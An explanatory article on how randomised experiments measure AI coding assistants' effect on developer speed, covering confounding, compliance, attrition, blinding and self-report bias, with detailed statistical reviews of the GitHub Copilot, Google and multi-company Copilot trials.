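# Controlled experiments on AI assistance in software development: how they are designed and how far to trust what developers report

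## What a comparison with and without AI has to establish

AI coding assistants are programs that write or change source code when a programmer types the start of a line or describes in ordinary words what the code should do. Since 2022, researchers at companies, universities and non-profit institutes have run experiments on how these assistants affect programmers' work, above all whether they make it faster. Employers want to know because they pay for the tools. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, also wants to know because AI companies consist largely of people writing software, so an assistant that speeds up programmers may also speed up AI research.

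Suppose a developer has just fixed a bug in 40 minutes with an assistant's help. How long would the fix have taken without it? Nobody can observe the answer. The developer could undo the fix and start again unaided, but now knows where the bug was. A colleague could try instead, but the colleague is a different person with a different knowledge of the code. Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental health researchers, write the effect of a treatment on one case *i* as

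τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

where Yᵢ(1) is the outcome with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) the outcome without it. Here both are working times, and a negative τ means that AI saved time. Only one of the two times ever comes about. The other is the counterfactual, the outcome under the condition that did not happen, and every method of estimating the effect of AI is a way of filling in that missing number.

### Making the two groups alike

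Comparing tasks that developers did with AI to tasks they did without it can mislead. Suppose a team has ten small fixes that take one hour each and ten large changes that take five hours each. Its AI assistant has no effect on how long any task takes, but the developers have not noticed. They like the assistant for small fixes, so they use it on eight of those and on only two of the large changes.

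| How tasks come to be done with AI | Tasks with AI | Tasks without AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers choose | 8 small, 2 large: 1.8 hours on average | 2 small, 8 large: 4.2 hours | 57% less time |
| Lottery, even draw | 5 small, 5 large: 3.0 hours | 5 small, 5 large: 3.0 hours | None |
| Lottery, slightly uneven draw | 6 small, 4 large: 2.6 hours | 4 small, 6 large: 3.4 hours | 24% less time |

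The difficulty of the task influenced both the use of AI and the time taken, so a manager who compares the averages in the first row and concludes that the assistant more than halves working time may be wrong. Statisticians call this confounding, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, because wealthier people have both more room for books and better dental care.

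Developers turn to AI for the tasks where they expect it to help, as METR (2026) points out in an analysis of transcripts from coding sessions. This can distort a comparison of work done with and without AI, and so can differences between the people in each group. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gave AI to participants who already used it often and withheld it from those who had little or no experience with it. The paper acknowledges that the two groups may differ in ways other than familiarity with the tool.

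Random assignment removes the developers' choice. The team draws lots to put ten tasks in the treatment condition, where AI assistance is available, and ten in the control condition, where it is not. Neither difficulty nor any other feature of the tasks, recorded or not, affects the draw. On average over many draws, the control tasks therefore take as long as the treatment tasks would have taken without AI.

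Any single draw can still be uneven. With these 20 tasks, only about a third of draws give the even split in the second row, and nearly half give a six-four split in one direction or the other. The main remedy is to use more tasks. With 2,000 tasks in the same proportions, the typical gap between the two averages due to luck alone shrinks from about 55 minutes to about five. Researchers can also correct for unevenness they can see. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, using forecasts of task length that developers had made before the draw.

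A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that chance leaves in a result. Suppose a trial finds that AI shortens tasks by 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% shorter to 5% longer. Given sampling error, the data are reasonably compatible with any effect in that range, including none at all and a saving of a fifth of the time, so it would be wrong to report that the trial found no effect. Many readers think the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, which *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* counts among the most common misreadings. The percentage describes the procedure. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided that every assumption behind the calculation is correct, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses. If the team in the earlier example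 kept choosing as before through 20,000 tasks, its interval would be very narrow but still around 57%.

### What the lottery assigns

The unit of assignment is what researchers randomly assign to work with or without AI, which can be a person, a team or a single task. In a between-person design, each participant works in only one of these conditions. Programmers differ greatly in speed, so this design needs many participants for those differences to even out between the groups. In a within-person design, each participant works in both conditions, so researchers can compare the same person's work with and without AI.

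When each participant works both with and without AI, one condition comes after the other. By the second task, participants have had practice and may also be tired. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), in which every participant worked once with an assistant and once without, names both problems. Researchers usually counterbalance the conditions so that each order occurs equally often. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025) did this with three tasks in a single session. Counterbalancing spreads practice and fatigue evenly across the conditions, but it cannot undo carry-over. A developer who watches an assistant solve a login problem in the morning still knows the solution in the afternoon, when the assistant is off limits, so the control condition includes some of the benefit of AI.

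The benefits of AI can also spread between colleagues. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a catalogue of 33 recommendations, gives the example of an employee with AI who shares the templates it produces with teammates who don't have it. Randomizing whole teams keeps this help within one condition, but a trial of 200 developers in ten teams then has only ten independently assigned units.

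Trials also differ in where the work comes from. Researchers may write one task for all participants, so that the difficulty is equal, or they may use current tasks from the participants' jobs, which vary widely but are the work people care about.

### What can go wrong after the draw, and before it

Compliance is the extent to which participants stick to the condition they were assigned. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on people working with language models. One of them expected far more cheating than in drug trials. A patient in a control group would struggle to get an unapproved drug, but a participant in an AI experiment can easily open a chatbot in a browser.

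Suppose the team now has an assistant that works, and it cuts the average task from 3.0 hours to 2.4. Developers don't use it on a quarter of the treatment tasks and secretly use it on a tenth of the control tasks. If those tasks are otherwise typical, the average is 2.55 hours in the treatment group and 2.94 in the control group. The difference of 0.39 hours between the groups as assigned is the intention-to-treat effect. It is smaller than the 0.6 hours that the assistant saves when developers use it, but it preserves the comparison that the lottery set up, and the *Principles and Guidelines* recommend it as the main result. As a secondary check, researchers can divide the effect by the difference in use between the groups, which is 75% minus 10%. Dividing 0.39 by 0.65 gives 0.6 hours, the saving when developers use the assistant. This calculation is valid only if the assigned condition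 affects working time solely through use of the assistant.

In *Echoes of AI* (2025), one developer assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers moved that person to the AI group. Moving one person makes little difference, but regrouping many participants by what they did would let developers' own choices affect who is in each group, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

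What counts as compliance depends on the treatment. METR's trials compare an AI-allowed condition with an AI-disallowed one. Developers in the AI-allowed condition may ignore AI if they think it will not help, so the trials estimate the effect of being allowed to use AI.

Attrition is the loss of participants or tasks after assignment. In the earlier example of the useless assistant and the even draw, each side has five small and five large tasks. If developers who have to work without AI get discouraged and abandon two of the large tasks, the control average falls from 3.0 hours to 2.5 while the treatment average stays at 3.0, and AI appears to make work 20% slower. The *Principles and Guidelines* describe a related case, in which the control participants who struggle most drop out and leave a more skilled control group. They say that this inflates the apparent benefit of AI, but it would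 shrink that benefit.

Selection bias arises before random assignment, when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out in a way related to the effect being measured. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part because they would have to do half their work without it, random assignment still makes the comparison fair among those who remain, but the estimate is too low for developers in general. Researchers cannot tell how much too low from the participants' data alone.

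### Everyone knows who has the assistant

Drug trials can blind patients to which treatment they are getting by giving the control group a pill that looks like the real one. Trials of coding assistants can't blind the people doing the work, because they talk to the assistant and their work revolves around it, as researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed. Giving the control group the same editor with the AI features switched off rules out the editor's design as an explanation for any difference, but participants will still notice that the assistant is missing.

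Knowing whether they have AI changes how hard developers try. Those in the control group may feel unfairly treated and put in less effort. If that raises their average time from 3.0 hours to 3.3, an assistant that makes no difference will appear to save 9%. They may instead work harder to prove that they can keep up, which hides a real saving. Developers with AI may put in extra effort because they guess what the researchers hope to find, or because the tool is new, though the effect of novelty wears off. Since these effects work in different directions, researchers can't simply subtract them afterwards.

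Whether the effect of developers' expectations counts as an error depends on how the result will be used. If an employer is deciding whether to buy licences, its staff will know they have the tool, and their enthusiasm is part of what the employer gets. But the same enthusiasm distorts a measurement of what the AI system itself can do. Researchers can at least blind the graders by removing the author and condition from each piece of code and shuffling the order. This protects judgements of quality, but developers' expectations can still affect how long they take.

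### Asking people instead

A measured outcome comes from a clock, a software log, a test or an independent grader. A self-report is what participants say about their own work, whether in a survey, a diary or an interview. Surveys ask many people the same written questions. Diaries ask for short entries at regular intervals, close to the events. Interviews are conversations, usually based on a prepared list of questions, though the interviewer may depart from it. Measurements and self-reports are easy to confuse in print because they can share a name. In their literature review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found that "task time" can mean a direct measurement, a rating on a scale, an estimated percentage or a remark in an interview.

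Researchers use thematic coding to turn interviews or diary notes into findings. They label passages, group the labels into recurring themes, and revise the groups until they stop changing. Paskov and colleagues had two people code every transcript and ended with 30 codes in seven categories. They chose not to measure agreement between the coders because their aim was interpretation. Other studies do measure it, and the coders in *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* reached a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A high kappa shows that two coders read the text the same way, but it doesn't show whether the speaker was right.

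Self-reports about speed can be wrong partly because people remember time badly. AI has made it harder to recall how long a task took. Developers told METR that they struggled to do so when they had worked on something else while the AI was running. A diary helps because developers record the time sooner after the task.

Counterfactual questions ask how long the work would have taken without AI, which even a respondent with a perfect memory cannot recall, because that version never happened. METR (2026), reporting on a survey about AI use, warns against taking such answers at face value, since participants in its early-2025 study had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Respondents may also misremember the past they are comparing with. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), which had survey respondents rate work with and without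 AI side by side, lists contrast and nostalgia among its threats to validity.

Sometimes no good comparison is possible, because the work would not have existed without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that engineers without AI would build less or build differently. It therefore helps to separate the speed gain, or how much faster given tasks go with AI, from the value gain, or how much more valuable a person's whole output becomes. Someone who uses AI to build nice-to-have tools in a tenth of the time has a large speed gain but perhaps a small value gain.

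The third source of error is the wish to give the expected answer. Developers may praise AI to look up to date, or play down their use of it to avoid seeming dependent. In METR's survey, its own staff reported a smaller change in value than any other subgroup. METR suspects this is because the staff had its earlier findings about overestimation in mind.

A larger sample reduces only some of these errors. Memory errors in both directions tend to cancel out, but if respondents all misjudge how the work would have gone without AI, or share an idea of the right answer, the resulting bias is as large among 5,000 respondents as among 50.

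### A treatment that changes every year

In 2022 "with AI" mostly meant line completion, in which GitHub Copilot proposed the rest of a line or function while the programmer typed. Developers then began asking questions in chat windows and copying the answers into their code. By early 2025 code editors such as Cursor included an agent that could search and edit files and run commands. During that year many open-source developers took up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which work through a programming task with little supervision, and some developers now run several at once. A tool can also change in the middle of a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues of a model that had begun to refuse more requests after an update. The meaning of "without AI" also varies. Editors completed words and names long before Copilot, and Becker and colleagues banned completion by language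 models in their control condition but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally. The survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, from November 2026, did not define "programming with AI", so one respondent may have had line completion in mind and another a coding agent.

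## One set task for two groups in the Copilot and Google trials

The simplest experiment gives the same task to two groups of programmers, lets one group use AI and compares how long they take. GitHub ran a well-known trial of this kind with freelancers in 2022, and Google ran one with its own engineers in 2024. Each company tested its own tools, which newer ones have since replaced. At the time, GitHub Copilot only completed code, and Google's features wrote or adjusted short stretches of code inside an editor. By 2025, a quarter of professional developers said they used coding agents at least weekly, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). The two trials are therefore now mainly useful for showing how much an experiment with a set task can establish.

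### A toy web server for freelancers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the GitHub trial, which ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. The team came from GitHub, its parent company Microsoft, and MIT. They advertised for JavaScript developers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and sent 166 offers, which 95 developers accepted. They randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. Those who finished had six years of coding experience on average, and most were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan. The Copilot group watched a one-minute video about the tool. The control group could use anything except Copilot, including web search and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

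An HTTP server is the program that answers a browser's request for a web page. Participants wrote a toy version that did not use a network. It received a request as a string of text and had to return the right response as another string, such as the contents of a file, or error code 404 if the file did not exist. Everyone started with skeleton code and 12 automatic tests, which they could read but not change. Timing started when a participant's copy of the project was ready and stopped at the first submission that passed all 12 tests.

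Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, so the Copilot group needed 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. That range runs from about 34 minutes saved to almost two and a half hours, which would have cut the average time with Copilot to 18 minutes. The trial gave good evidence that Copilot saved time on this task, but the interval is too wide to justify reporting the saving to a decimal place.

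These averages leave out the people who didn't finish, 10 of the 45 with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without it. GitHub's blog post on the trial, *Research*, lists the higher completion rate with Copilot (78% against 70%) among the findings. But Peng and colleagues give an interval for this gap that runs from 11 percentage points in the control group's favour to 25 points in Copilot's, so the gap may be due to chance.

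Even if it is, attrition may have biased the comparison of times. If mainly slow people gave up, the trial understates the benefit of Copilot, because the control group lost more of them. But the trial could also overstate the benefit. The job advert mentioned Copilot, so some capable developers may have lost interest when they learned they would not get to try it, leaving a slower control group. The researchers could have avoided the problem by calculating what share of all 45 and all 50 people had passed the tests after one hour, two hours and so on, counting those who gave up as unfinished.

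Five people in the Copilot group never completed the sign-up and started without the tool. If they stayed in the group's average, as an intention-to-treat analysis requires, they probably reduced the difference between the groups.

The payment scheme may have made the measured effect larger. Participants earned $160 if they finished within 30 minutes, $120 within an hour, and so on down to $20 for anything over 150 minutes. Few salaried developers have such a strong reason to hurry. Pay stopped falling after 150 minutes, so anyone still working could take a break with the clock running. The average control participant took longer than 150 minutes. Four people took more than 300 minutes, all in the control group. Peng and colleagues report that the result holds without these four, but the scheme may have lengthened other slow times too.

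### What participants thought Copilot saved

After the task, the researchers asked the Copilot group how much faster Copilot had made them. The average estimate was 35%, well below the measured 55.8%.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Peng and colleagues describe the 35% as an increase in productivity. A developer who gets 35% more done per hour needs only 26% less time, while one who needs 55.8% less time gets 126% more done per hour. Respondents asked about being "faster" could use either scale, but they underestimated the gain whichever they used.

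The control group answered a similar question after watching a one-minute demonstration of Copilot. On average, they estimated that it would have saved them 35%, the same figure given by the group that had used it for an hour or so. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that people answered more from a general impression of AI than from their experience of the task. In the early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, developers erred in the opposite direction and overestimated the benefit, so no fixed correction will make such estimates accurate.

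The group that used Copilot valued it more than the control group did. When the researchers asked for the highest monthly price at which participants would still want to hear about its release, the Copilot group named $27 on average and the control group $17.

### A logging service for Google engineers

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, wanted a task closer to everyday work. They started from the toy server and looked for something Google developers do regularly that requires most of the company's programming tools. In June and July 2024 they recruited 96 full-time engineers who had worked at Google for at least a year, knew C++ and had some experience with this kind of system. They randomly assigned 48 to each condition.

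Participants received an unfinished change to Google's code, with ten files and 474 lines that they had not seen before. They had to turn it into a service that records a fictitious product's messages in the company's internal storage. This meant navigating the code, editing it, adding to it, and updating the tests and the files that control how the program is built. The task was complete when all tests passed. Eight engineers tried the task beforehand, and the researchers expected it to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours. Software logs recorded the time participants spent in the editor and in related tools such as code search.

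The treatment group used three AI features. One completed code as the developer typed, another adapted pasted code to the surrounding code, and a third changed code following instructions in ordinary language. Every Google developer already had access to all three, so the Google trial took tools away from its control group, whereas GitHub's gave its treatment group a new one. Engineers who relied on the features every day may have been slower without them than if they had never had them, but the treatment group needed less time to learn the tools. The researchers also gave all participants the same training in the features before randomly assigning them to groups.

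All but three of the 96 participants finished, which leaves little room for bias from attrition. The average was 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a difference of 16%. The better-known figure of 21% comes from a regression, a calculation that estimates the effect of AI while allowing for other differences between the people in the two groups:

log(time) = constant + β₁ × AI + β₂ × coding hours + β₃ × seniority + β₄ × previous AI use + error

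"AI" is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and "coding hours" is 1 for people who code at least five hours a day and 0 for everyone else. The model uses the logarithm of time, so it compares ratios of times instead of minutes, and a few people who take four hours affect the result less than they would affect an ordinary average. The estimate for β₁ was −0.24, which corresponds to a 21% reduction in time, since 1 − e^(−0.24) is about 0.21. Other analyses of the same data give somewhat different results.

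| Comparison | Time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes, no adjustment | 16% less | 37% less to 6% more |
| Log times, adjusted for knowledge of C++ and of logging systems | 26% less | 44% less to 2% less |
| Log times, adjusted for coding hours, seniority and AI use | 21% less | 40% less to 3% more |
| Log times, adjusted for all five | 22% less | 41% less to 3% more |

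Paradis and colleagues give the interval in the third row, on the log scale, and the others follow approximately from their standard errors.

Most of the gap between 26% and 21% comes from a chance imbalance between the groups. In the AI group, 44% coded at least five hours a day, compared to 28% of the control group, and people who coded that much finished faster with or without AI. Their advantage was 0.38 on the log scale. Multiplying this by the 16-percentage-point imbalance gives 0.06, which is the difference between the estimates of −0.30 and −0.24 behind the second and third rows. Participants reported their coding hours before they were assigned to groups, so the experiment can't have influenced their answers, and adjusting for them is sound.

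In their abstract, the researchers write that AI "significantly shortened" the time on task and then give the 21%, but these statements rest on different analyses. The unadjusted comparison of log times has a p-value of 0.038, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI made no difference. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. The adjusted analysis that yields 21% has a p-value of 0.086. The change matters little for anyone deciding whether to use the tools, since a saving is the more likely reading of the data in both analyses. But the data are also compatible with no saving, and a reader who remembers only "significantly" and "21%" will not know that.

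### Skill as noise

Both trials had a between-person design, so differences in speed between programmers obscured the effect of AI. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) collected working times for 61 tasks from earlier software experiments to measure these differences. A famous claim that the slowest programmers take 28 times as long as the fastest came from a study of 12 people, and it was wrong even for them. Prechelt found that the slower half of a group typically takes about twice as long as the faster half. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual times lie from the average, was typically about half of the average. Google's engineers varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes around an average of 104, even though they all worked for the same company and had passed the same entry criteria.

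Suppose a task takes 100 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 50 minutes, and a trial has 50 people in each group. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is the typical error due to luck in who ends up where, is

50 × √(2/50) = 10 minutes

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, or 20 minutes here. If the trial finds that AI saves 20 minutes, the interval runs from 0 to 40 minutes, close to Google's result. Cutting the margin to 5 minutes would take 800 people in each group, because dividing the margin by four requires 16 times as many people.

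Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If AI really saves 10 minutes in this example, the result will be statistically significant only when luck has pushed the estimate up to about 20 minutes. If researchers publish mainly significant results, readers will see mostly the inflated ones. Prechelt found larger effects in experiments with smaller groups, as one would expect from chance. Some effects remained very large after he subtracted the typical contribution of chance, and he suspected that the tasks in those experiments favoured one condition or isolated a narrow part of programming to an unrealistic degree. He measured an effect by dividing the slower group's average time by the faster group's and subtracting one. Only a tenth of his experiments had effects above 1.0 before he corrected for chance. By this measure, the effect was 1.26 in the GitHub trial and 0.19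 in the Google trial.

Claims about who gains most from AI are even less reliable. Peng and colleagues conclude that less experienced developers benefited more (p = 0.063), while Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI may help senior engineers more (p = 0.71). An employer can't use either trial to decide whether to buy licences for juniors or seniors first. The difference in effect between two halves of the participants has twice the standard error of the overall effect, because each half contains fewer people and the errors of both estimates add up. In Google's data, the standard error was 0.14 for the overall effect and 0.29 for the difference between people who code a lot and people who code less. A trial would need about four times as many participants to measure such a difference as precisely as the overall effect.

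### What a shared task buys, and its price

When everyone does the same work, no group can end up with the easier tasks. Automatic tests apply the same standard to everyone's code, whether or not they had AI. Because the researchers define completion in advance, developers can't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting their work into more pieces, as they can when researchers count output. Software also records how long the task takes, so developers don't have to remember.

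Setting everyone the same task means researchers have to choose work that is short and self-contained. The advert for the GitHub trial described a task of about an hour, and the instructions listed everything the toy server had to do. Much of a developer's job is working out what the program should do, along with meetings, reviews and planning. If coding of this kind takes up 40% of someone's week and AI shortens it by 55.8%, the week's work shrinks by only about 22%. Google's task included more of the surrounding work, such as searching and building, but it still had exact instructions and a definite solution, which Paradis and colleagues acknowledge real work often lacks.

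Set tasks also remove the advantage of knowing the code. GitHub's freelancers started with little more than an empty file. Google's engineers knew the company's tools but not the ten files they had to change. At work, developers often return to code they wrote themselves, so they have less need for an assistant to explain it or suggest the next step. Both trials may therefore overstate the benefit for such developers, which is one reason Becker and colleagues later used live tasks from projects their participants knew well.

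Becker and colleagues also object that the toy server probably resembles much of the code that language models are trained on. This is plausible, because simple web servers are a standard exercise in programming tutorials. But the control group could look up the same tutorials, so Copilot's advantage lay in delivering and adapting familiar code faster than developers could by searching the web. The objection applies less to Google's task, which depended on private infrastructure, although the company's models may have learned from its internal code. The smaller effect at Google is consistent with AI helping more on familiar tasks, but the trials differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

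Passing the tests also says little about whether the code is any good. Neither trial examined quality, which later experiments graded separately.

The confidence intervals don't account for any of these problems. They allow for the chance assignment of developers to groups, but each trial had only one task, so there is no way to calculate how much the result would vary between tasks. Even with 10,000 freelancers, GitHub would have obtained a very precise estimate only for writing a toy web server. Wittig and colleagues found in their review that studies that considered task complexity tended to report smaller benefits for more complex tasks.

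A set task can even favour the group without AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a very small company trial in which developers worked on several set tasks under time limits, some with a coding agent. On the first day, developers with the agent finished only 3 of 12 attempts in time. On one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes. With so few people, the difference could easily be luck, and because of the time limit we don't know how long the unfinished attempts would have taken. But a company that had tried only this task would have drawn the opposite conclusion from GitHub's.

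Paradis and colleagues think Copilot appeared to save so much more time than Google's tools mainly because Upwork freelancers vary more in experience and expertise than Google engineers. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which compares the GitHub trial to the one by Becker and colleagues, puts more weight on the difference between a self-contained exercise and work in a large existing project. Both explanations are reasonable, but the GitHub and Google trials also differed in the tools, the pay and the year, and neither was designed to separate these influences. The size of the gap is also unclear. The unadjusted averages give savings of 56% for Copilot and 16% for Google's tools, but a rough calculation from the published intervals and standard errors gives this 40-point gap a margin of error of about 40 points in either direction.

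Set tasks also become outdated as tools improve. A current coding agent can write the toy server from the instructions and run the 12 tests by itself, so repeating the GitHub trial would mostly measure how quickly participants hand over the instructions. Researchers still use the design with newer tools, but they have started to assess more than the finished program. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), separate groups worked with coding agents or chatbots, and the researchers then tested whether participants understood the resulting code and could extend it.

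## Randomising access inside companies, with output counts and work diaries

A company can test an assistant by giving it to a random selection of its developers and counting what those with and without it produce over the following months of their usual work. The result covers whatever the developers were working on at the time, including old code and vague requirements, which the GitHub and Google trials left out. But the company has less control than it would with a set task, because it can't make people use the tool and the developers aren't all doing the same work.

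*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials that randomised access inside companies, with 4,867 developers in total. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller trial at Microsoft that collected daily work diaries as well as software logs. All four trials tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, before developers had coding agents.

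### Three ways of handing out Copilot

Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the three trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, stressed to MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the experiments and that the researchers only analysed the data. This helps explain why the designs differ so much.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
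|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at the start | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Unit of assignment | Person (616 people) or team (1,130 people, about six per team) | Person | Team |
| Period of unequal access | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | About six weeks in autumn 2023 |
| Encouragement | Email and two reminders | Email, training, nudges from managers | Invitation only |
| Weekly pull requests per developer before the trial (control group) | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

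The manufacturer had no lasting control group. Every team got an invitation within about six weeks, and the lottery decided only the order. Teams still waiting served as the comparison for teams that already had access.

The main outcome was the number of pull requests per week. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits to colleagues for review before it becomes part of the shared code. Cui and colleagues also counted commits, the smaller sets of changes that a developer saves along the way, and builds, which turn the code into a program that can run.

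Weekly pull request counts vary widely. Developers at Microsoft completed a pull request in 37% of weeks, and those at Accenture in 13%, but one Microsoft developer completed 892 in a single week, presumably with a script. The standard deviation of the weekly count at Microsoft was 1.7 times the average, whereas for working times in Google's trial it was a little over half the average. Because of this variation, trials with thousands of developers can still produce imprecise estimates.

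### From the offer to the tool

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. In April the company gave the control group access earlier than planned, because its members had started asking for it. The groups' use of Copilot therefore differed substantially for only about the last two months of the eight-month trial. Before April, about 0.5% of the control group had access because they worked on related products.

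Developers at Accenture took up Copilot faster. Just over 60% of the treatment group tried it within a couple of months, and only one person in the control group started early. In all three companies, 30% to 40% of developers with access never tried it.

An example shows why dividing the effect of an offer by the difference in use gives the effect of the tool. Suppose a company offers an assistant to a random half of its developers, and that half then completes 4% more pull requests than the control group. This 4% difference is the intention-to-treat effect. Of the developers with the offer, 40% use the assistant, while 10% of the control group get access on their own and use it too.

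The next step is to sort developers by what they would do with and without an offer:

- Enthusiasts use the assistant either way. They make up 10% of developers, since that is the share who use it in the control group.
- Refusers don't use it even when the company offers it. They make up 60%, the share of non-users among those with the offer.
- Persuadable developers use it only if they get the offer. They are the remaining 30%.

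The lottery spreads all of them evenly across both groups. The offer makes no difference to what enthusiasts or refusers do, so it shouldn't change their output. The whole difference of 4% must come from the persuadable 30%:

4% ÷ (40% − 10%) = 13.3%

Economists call this the local average treatment effect. It is the average effect on people who used the tool because they were offered it, and it does not cover people who refused, who may have good reasons for refusing. The 13.3% is also a percentage of the average developer's output. If the developers who took up the tool because of the offer write only half as many pull requests as the average developer, the same extra work raises their own output by 27%. Cui and colleagues also express their effects as percentages of the control group's average.

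The calculation needs several assumptions besides a fair lottery. It assumes that the offer affects output only by getting people to use the assistant. Accenture's offer came with a training session and attention from managers, which might make people work harder whether or not they use Copilot. If such attention alone raised output by 1% in the example, only 3 of the 4 points would be due to the assistant, and its effect would be 10%. The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the offer encourages, such as using the assistant only when the company hasn't offered it, which is a safe assumption when the control group has no access. Finally, it assumes that one developer's offer doesn't change the output of colleagues in the control group, which is much less safe.

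Dividing also magnifies the uncertainty, so if the effect of the offer is unclear, the estimated effect of the tool will be too. If the 4% has a margin of error of 6 points, the 13.3% has a margin of 20 points.

The appendix by Cui and colleagues reports effects for the period before the control groups got access. At Microsoft, offering Copilot raised pull requests by 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8 points, and using it raised them by 22.2%, with a standard error of 22.0. The ratio of the two effects implies that use differed between the groups by only about 18 percentage points over those 29 weeks. The difference was small because most people who signed up did so near the end. At Accenture, the offer raised pull requests by 9.4% and use raised them by 18.7%, again with standard errors about as large as the effects.

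In these calculations, a developer counts as a user from their first day with Copilot, even if they later stop using it. The estimates therefore average over developers who came to rely on it and those who tried it only briefly.

For a manager who plans to buy licences and let staff decide whether to use them, the relevant estimate is the effect of offering access. But Cui and colleagues warn against assuming that take-up will stay at its early level. By January 2024, 76% of Microsoft's original treatment group had adopted Copilot, and an offer has a larger effect when more people accept it.

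### What the three trials add up to

Cui and colleagues' main estimate is that using Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26%. They averaged the three companies' estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

| | Effect of use on pull requests | Standard error | Approximate 95% confidence interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27.4% | 12.9 | +2% to +53% | 64% |
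| Accenture | +17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | +54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | +26.1% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% | |

Each estimate's weight is proportional to one divided by its standard error squared. The manufacturer accounted for 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, because its early teams got access just a few weeks before the others. The total of 4,867 developers makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, since most of the result comes from the 1,521 developers in the Microsoft analysis.

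Microsoft's 27.4% is higher than the 22.2% above because the researchers used a longer period and gave more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed more in their use of Copilot. The weighting is reasonable, because a week in which hardly anyone in either group uses the tool adds mostly noise. But without it, the same longer period gives estimates of 10.5% for Microsoft (standard error 24.8) and 18.7% for the three companies combined (standard error 15.1), and neither differs clearly from zero. Nobody had registered a plan for the analysis beforehand. The entry in the trial registry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from ten months after the last trial ended. Nothing suggests that the researchers chose the weighting for its result, but readers have no earlier plan to check it against.

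Cui and colleagues also left out a fourth trial. Accenture started it in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the participants. The layoffs hit both groups equally, so the 204 developers who remained still allow a fair comparison in principle. But Microsoft had not kept complete records of who used Copilot, so the researchers had to assume that nobody in the control group used it until October. On that assumption, they estimated that Copilot reduced pull requests by 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. Leaving it out is defensible, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting it.

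Copilot probably raised the number of pull requests, by anything from a few percent to nearly half. The version accepted by *Management Science* is also called *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. It keeps the 26% estimate and adds to the abstract that "results vary across experiments".

Cui and colleagues point out that their estimate is well below the GitHub trial's. The gap is even larger when both results are expressed as time saved per task. Completing 26% more pull requests in the same working time means spending about 21% less time on each, compared with 55.8% less on the GitHub trial's toy web server. Some of the gap is unsurprising, since writing code is only part of a developer's job.

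The same data can be used to estimate Copilot's effect as if there had been no lottery. A difference-in-differences analysis compares how people's output changed when they adopted Copilot with how it changed over the same period among people who had not. This gives an effect of 7.6% for Microsoft, far below the estimate based on the lottery, and 52.7% for Accenture, far above it. Chance may account for some of this, and the two methods measure the effect on somewhat different people. Still, a company that knows only who adopted the tool can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

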